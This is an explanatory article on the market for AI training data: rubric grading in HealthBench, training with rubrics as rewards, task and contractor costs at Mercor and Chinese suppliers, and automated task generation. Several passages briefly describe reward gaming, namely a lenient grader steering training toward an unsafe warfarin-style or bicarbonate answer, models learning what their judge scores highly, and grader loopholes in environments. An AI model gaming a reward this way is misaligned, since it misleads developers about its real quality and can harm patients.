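OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) is a benchmark of 5,000 realistic health conversations, with grading criteria written by physicians. If a developer trained a model on these conversations, the model's score would no longer show how well it handles new ones.

*Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) gives two of the criteria. An answer earns 7 points for explaining that antibiotics don't treat viral infections and loses 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed one.

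Both criteria could apply to a single hypothetical patient who takes warfarin, has a cold, forgot last night's tablet, and asks whether to get antibiotics and what to do about the tablet. Suppose the rubric also gives 5 points for telling the patient to ask a pharmacist about the missed dose. The score is the total points for the criteria met, divided by the maximum of 12. An answer that rules out antibiotics and tells the patient to ask a pharmacist scores 100%. One that only rules out antibiotics scores 7/12, or 58%. One that rules out antibiotics but recommends a double dose scores (7 − 8)/12, or −8%.

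Criteria for a particular question can catch mistakes that general ones miss, because a physician who knows the mistakes people make with warfarin, for example, can tell the grader what to look for. Agnoli and colleagues searched Google for 3,611 HealthBench questions and had GPT-4.1 grade the AI-written summaries at the top of the results. It found no factual errors in 93.4% of the summaries to which a general criterion applied. But where physicians had named a specific false or harmful claim to avoid, 22.2% of the summaries made such a claim, as did 28% of those that had passed the general check.

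The model that grades the answers also has to apply the criteria correctly. OpenAI compared GPT-4.1's verdicts with physicians' using macro-F1, which accounts for both missed criteria and false passes and equals 1 for perfect agreement. When Agnoli and colleagues repeated the test on 3,000 answers, GPT-4.1 scored 0.707 against the physicians, who scored 0.681 against one another. In *MeditronFO* (2026), the open model Gemma-4-31B did about as well, scoring 0.698 compared with 0.672 for physicians.

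These results are weaker evidence than they look, because the physicians' verdicts cover only 34 consensus criteria, which many conversations share. In Agnoli and colleagues' sample, 85% of the criteria were specific to one conversation, and this test doesn't cover them. In *MeditronFO*, Gemma gave one of OpenAI's models a score 6.9 points higher than OpenAI had published using GPT-4.1, but its score on the consensus criteria was 6.4 points lower. Two graders can therefore match physicians about equally well on the shared criteria and still disagree substantially about the rest.

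A grader that added seven points to every answer would do no harm in training with GRPO, which subtracts the average score of the attempts at each task. A grader that was lenient only towards some answers, such as long ones, would do the same harm as any other biased judge.

### Training on rubrics

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether rubrics work as a reward by using GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on about 20,000 medical questions, with 16 attempts at each. Hiring physicians to write a rubric for each question would have cost too much, so GPT-4o wrote the rubrics from reference answers.

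One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends only about 150, because correcting the acidity too quickly can cause harm. Each grading criterion belongs to one of four categories, and one of the methods tested gave each category a fixed weight. The table applies those weights to two hypothetical answers. The first gives the full 780 milliequivalents without a warning. The second gives 150 and explains why, but leaves out the calculation.

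| Criterion | Weight | Full dose | Safe dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | Met | – |
| Recommends about 150 units | 1.0 | – | Met |
| Explains why to correct only part of the problem at first | 0.7 | – | Met |
| Shows the calculation, then the adjusted dose | 0.7 | – | – |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | Met | – |
| Notes how severe the problem is | 0.3 | Met | – |
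| Mentions the risk of correcting too fast | 0.9 | – | Met |
| Score out of 5.3 | | 38% | 49% |

The safe answer scores only slightly higher. If a lenient grader also credited the first answer for showing its calculation, that answer would score 51% and beat the safe one, and training would favour the unsafe dose. HealthBench's large negative scores make this outcome less likely.

Gunjal and colleagues found that fixed weights for the criteria could be brittle. They got better results overall by showing the judge all the criteria and asking for a single score from 1 to 10. To compare sources of rubrics, they used this score as the reward in training on about 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested on 1,000 others.

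| Training method | Score on new questions |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4% |
| RL, judge sees only the question and the answer | 23.9% |
| RL, judge also sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
| RL, rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| RL, rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| RL, rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

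Rubrics clearly beat a judge's general impression. In the bottom two rows, the physicians' rubrics did no better than a model's, which is more surprising. The researchers work for Scale AI, which sells human-written data, so a better result for the physicians would have suited their employer more. The model did need good reference answers to write its rubrics, though. Rubrics it wrote without them were barely better than showing the judge a reference answer instead of a rubric.

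The same small model, GPT-4o-mini, gave the rewards in training and graded the final test, so some of the gain may come from learning to write answers that this model scores highly. A separate experiment on science questions eases this concern because it used a multiple-choice test with an answer key. Training on rubrics improved results on that test by up to 7% relative to training on overall scores that the judge gave without a rubric.

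In another test, removing the criteria about mistakes to avoid made no difference. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that models write such criteria badly, because predicting the most common or serious mistakes takes experience. Physicians may add the most by writing these criteria.

Rubrics can also supplement automatic checks. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes maths rubrics that penalise faulty reasoning steps that a check of the final answer would miss. It also covers an experiment in which using automatic checks for some questions and rubrics for others worked better than using either alone.

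### What a task costs

Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, according to Barber and Denain's interviewees. A few complex programming tasks cost $20,000. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a complicated program such as Slack can cost $300,000. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI has bought hundreds of website copies. Sellers charge four to five times as much for work they agree not to sell to anyone else.

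Whether $2,000 is a lot depends on what the developer spends on using the task. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimated this cost. They assumed that a model makes 64 attempts at each task, that each attempt takes 500,000 tokens, and that a million tokens cost $15, the price at which xAI then sold the output of its Grok 4 model:

$$64 \times 500{,}000 \times \frac{\$15}{1{,}000{,}000} = \$480$$

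If the developer uses the task in five training runs, the computing costs $2,400. Erdil and colleagues compare using a cheap task in such expensive training to putting cheap tyres on a Ferrari. They predicted that developers would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task. Their company, Mechanize, sells such tasks, so it would benefit if developers paid more.

The $2,400 estimate is probably too high. Attempts averaged about 100,000 tokens when Erdil and colleagues wrote, and the 500,000 figure was a forecast for a year later. A developer's own computing may also cost less than the price it charges customers, although Erdil and colleagues argue that the developer gives up that price when it uses the capacity instead of selling it. They say the figure of 64 attempts comes from DeepSeek-R1's training, but R1-Zero made only 16 attempts at each question. With 16 attempts, the cost falls to $120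 per run, or $600 over five runs.

The conclusion depends on these assumptions. Suppose one supplier charges $100 per task, and 30% of its tasks are broken and useless for training. Another charges $1,000, and only 5% are broken. If the developer doesn't spot the broken tasks in advance, and computing costs $2,400 per task, a working task costs about $3,570 from either supplier. If computing costs $600, a working task costs $1,000 from the cheap supplier and about $1,680 from the expensive one. Paying more for quality therefore makes sense only when computing is expensive enough, or when far more than 30% of the cheap tasks are broken.

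### Mercor and its contractors

The best-documented seller is Mercor, which was founded in San Francisco in 2023 to match foreign engineers with technology companies and now hires professionals to produce training data. It took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, according to financial documents described in The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. About 91% of that money came from companies that build foundation models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In November it raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, according to its chief executive's announcement, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026).

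Depending on so few customers is risky. Scale AI was once one of the largest suppliers, but after Meta absorbed much of it in 2025, several rival developers largely stopped using it to keep Meta from seeing what data they wanted. Mercor lost Meta's business after a security breach in March 2026, and Meta hadn't returned by July. Mercor has since bought Deeptune, a maker of environments that Mercor's chief executive had invested in (Dina, 2026, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*).

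Advertised pay varies widely. In October 2026, recruiters offered up to $400 an hour for a civil rights lawyer, $170 for a condensed matter physicist and up to $120 for a software engineer, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). A year earlier, Mercor's contract work paid $20 to $185 an hour, and a competitor, Surge AI, offered up to $1,000 to start-up chief executives and venture capitalists, according to Slashdot's summary, *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*.

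Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, according to 茄子 (2026), *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* ("The AI 'data factory' behind OpenAI and Anthropic"), a Chinese article based on the same financial documents. If that share held for each task, a $2,000 task would pay for a little over three hours of the $400-an-hour lawyer's time, or 11 hours of the $120-an-hour engineer's. A $200 task would pay for 20 minutes of the lawyer's time, too little to write a careful rubric.

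The highest rates are a poor guide to what most contractors earn. Two-thirds of $614 million is about $409 million, or $15.7 million a week over 26 weeks. Mercor estimates that around 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, according to The Verge and New York Magazine. That averages about $525 each per week before tax, or about ten hours' work at $50 an hour.

### Human data against computing power

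Zhu and Kang's *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* estimates that human data cost 3.1 times as much as computing in 2024. They divided the combined revenue of major data-labelling companies, including Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor, by the computing cost of the final training runs for leading models released that year, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1.

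That ratio compares a broad total with a narrow one. The revenue includes sales to every customer for any purpose, including data for experiments as well as finished models. The computing figure leaves out experiments, failed runs and models that were never released. The revenue estimates are also uncertain. Zhu and Kang quote $870 million for Scale AI's 2024 revenue, while Kourabi and Patel put it above $1.4 billion.

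Zhu and Kang also examine two individual models. RL for MiniMax-M1 used about $500,000 of computing and 140,000 training examples. At an assumed $100 each, the examples would have cost $14 million, or 28 times as much as the computing. SkyRL-SQL used $360 of computing and 600 examples, which would cost $60,000 at the same price. Both estimates assume that people wrote the examples from scratch. If a developer collected existing questions or had a model write them, the cost could be close to zero.

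Barber and Denain compare the cost of human data with that of all of a developer's research computing and reach the opposite conclusion. Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over a year, about 5% of the roughly $19 billion that OpenAI's research computing was on course to cost in 2026. The figures come from different companies, and Anthropic is the smaller one, but Barber and Denain still expect computing to cost far more.

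Human data can cost more than a model's final training run but far less than all of the developer's research computing. For example, a developer might spend $900 million on human data and $10 billion on research computing in a year, including $300 million on the final run of the model it releases. The human data would then cost three times as much as the final run and 9% as much as research computing. The second comparison better reflects the cost of developing a model, because the developer couldn't have planned the final run without doing experiments first.

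Neither ratio shows which input limits training, because a cheap input can still be scarce. A developer with $10 billion for computing could easily afford more tasks at $2,000 each. One company's founder told Barber and Denain that the main constraint on its revenue was the difficulty of producing more tasks of the required quality, which would mean that developers want more good tasks than they can buy.

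### Experts who use AI and orders full of padding

Barber and Denain's interviewees found it difficult to manage experts and check their work, but didn't think experts were especially hard to find. A researcher at a newer AI company asked how anyone could be sure that contractors were "not just using LLMs". Contractors paid by the hour may resist doing this, but those paid by the task can earn much more by pasting in a chatbot's answers. The buyer then pays an expert's rate for AI feedback. If the chatbot wrote the reference answer or the rubric, the new model is graded against a standard that includes the chatbot's mistakes.

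Environments have similar problems. One researcher complained that many suppliers use AI to throw together buggy copies of websites, which are useless for training. Interviewees said the most important requirement is that an environment be hard to game, and finding the loopholes in a grader takes many rounds of testing.

The worst examples come from China. 虎嗅网's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) ("The hidden world of large-model data") describes a leading Beijing developer's order for 100,000 questions with answers on law, medicine and programming, at 50 yuan each. The main contractor passed the work to a subcontractor at 30 yuan per item, and the subcontractor passed it on at 12 to 15. The students who did the work received 1.5 to 3 yuan per item, or 3–6% of what the developer paid.

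The buyers usually checked only 3–5% of the items. The contractors therefore prepared the first 5% carefully and filled the rest with text from automated scripts. This should work only if the buyer checks the items at the front. A random sample would be about 95% scripted text, and the buyer would notice at once.

Some Chinese suppliers also collect long worked solutions from leading foreign models, tidy the format and sell them as advanced reasoning data. Much of the article relies on anonymous insiders and other outlets' reporting, so it's hard to tell how common any of this is. Buyers have begun to test each supplier by training a model with and without its data, and they permanently exclude suppliers whose data don't help. This is a better check than reading samples because it measures whether the data improve the model. Mercor plans to open an office in Asia and sell to Chinese developers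 too, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

### Waiting for work

Briefly's *The laid-off lawyers and PhDs training AI to steal their careers* summarises an investigation by The Verge and New York Magazine that follows Katya, a former journalist who lost her prospects in content marketing to automation. A recruiter offered her copywriting work from $45 an hour. An AI interviewer called Melvin assessed her for Mercor, and she had to install monitoring software. She and hundreds of others wrote prompts, ideal answers and grading criteria, in tasks that took several hours each. She enjoyed the work itself but never learned which company's model she was training.

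It bothered contractors more that they never knew when tasks would be available. Almost Social's *Tuesday, 10 March 2026* (2026) reproduces a passage from the investigation in which workers rejoice at a 7 p.m. announcement of new tasks. One asked how long the tasks would last, and another wanted to know "whether I can sleep or not". Nobody answered, so they exchanged tips for staying awake. Even a good hourly rate doesn't provide a steady income if the tasks can run out overnight.

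Projects can also end without warning. According to an extract in Longreads, a screenwriter named Fowler was hired for and dismissed from seven projects on four platforms between February and April 2026. Sometimes the software vanished while she was typing a rubric. Mercor replied that it tries to give workers "as much notice as possible when these projects change", and other companies said much the same. These replies don't explain why Fowler got so little notice, but one likely reason is that developers change what they want to buy from month to month and suppliers pass the uncertainty on to contractors.

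Many contractors take this work because they can't find anything better. Futurism reports that one woman with an Ivy League doctorate was relying on food stamps when she applied for a Mercor job at $55 an hour, having failed to find a career position for more than a year. It also cites a study led by the labour researcher Tim Newman, which found that about 86% of data workers struggled to pay their bills last year and nearly a quarter relied on public assistance.

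The Chinese students earned far less than Mercor's contractors. If each item took ten minutes, they earned 9 to 18 yuan an hour, or roughly $1.30 to $2.70. Such low pay per item encourages workers to rush and do the work badly, which is also a problem for the developer who uses the data.

### Could models write the tasks themselves?

Foody expects demand for experts to grow as models improve, because every job will need AI agents and the United States alone has more than 800 occupations. He runs Mercor, so he has an interest in predicting this. *The data black hole at the center of AI* supports the same forecast with a different argument, that models have poor sample efficiency, meaning they need far more data than people do to learn the same thing. The essay estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language before adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds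 of trillions, at least 50,000 times as much. The gap persists after pretraining. The essay estimates that at least hundreds of experts supply data for each of a model's skills, whereas an educated person doesn't need a hundred teachers to learn a new programming language.

Making models larger won't solve this, according to the essay. A standard formula for the loss in pretraining adds two main terms, one that shrinks as the model grows and one that shrinks as the data grow. The two terms are similar in size when a developer balances them efficiently. An infinitely large model would eliminate the first term, so the second could double without making the total worse. The second term falls roughly with the 0.3 power of the amount of data, so doubling it reduces the data needed by a factor of 2<sup>1/0.3</sup>, or about ten, which is tiny compared with 50,000.

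However, the formula describes learning to predict text and may not apply to learning professional tasks from rubrics. Only a thousand demonstrations were enough to turn the pretrained LLaMA into a usable assistant. The number of experts that developers hire could also be well above the number needed to train their models.

Programming provides the best evidence that developers can get tasks without hiring experts. SWE-rebench collected 450,000 code changes from public projects and automatically produced 21,336 tasks from them. A model wrote the installation instructions, and a program confirmed that the original fix made the failing tests pass. SWE-smith has a model insert bugs into working code and keeps those that break at least one test. DeepSeek used 24,667 programming tasks from public code to train its V3.2 model. Buying that many at $200 to $2,000 each would have cost $5 million to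 $49 million.

These methods reuse tests that programmers had already written for their own projects. Lawyers and doctors rarely write anything comparable, so for their work a model also has to write the grading criteria. Gunjal and colleagues showed that a model can do this about as well as physicians if it has a good reference answer. The model that wrote the best rubrics in that comparison, o3-mini, is far less capable than today's models, which may need less help. According to the analysts Kourabi and Patel, people still wrote most rubrics in early 2026, but having models write them showed considerable promise.

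Copying by competitors could also reduce demand for this work. *The data black hole at the center of AI* says the best closed models lead open ones by only about four months because competitors can easily learn from a model's public outputs. A developer that pays five times the normal price for exclusive tasks can keep them secret, but releasing a model trained on them exposes some of what the model learned.

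Models seem likely to take over much of the rubric writing where textbooks and published answers already set the standard. They will have a harder time replacing people who know things nobody has written down. Foody points out that professional work depends partly on how the company does it, including its systems, policies and standards. A model can write a plausible rubric for an expense report, but somebody has to tell it that a particular company never reimburses taxis. Mercor appears to be planning for this shift. It expects AI developers to provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030, with most of the rest coming from start-ups and large companies that want models adapted to their own work.
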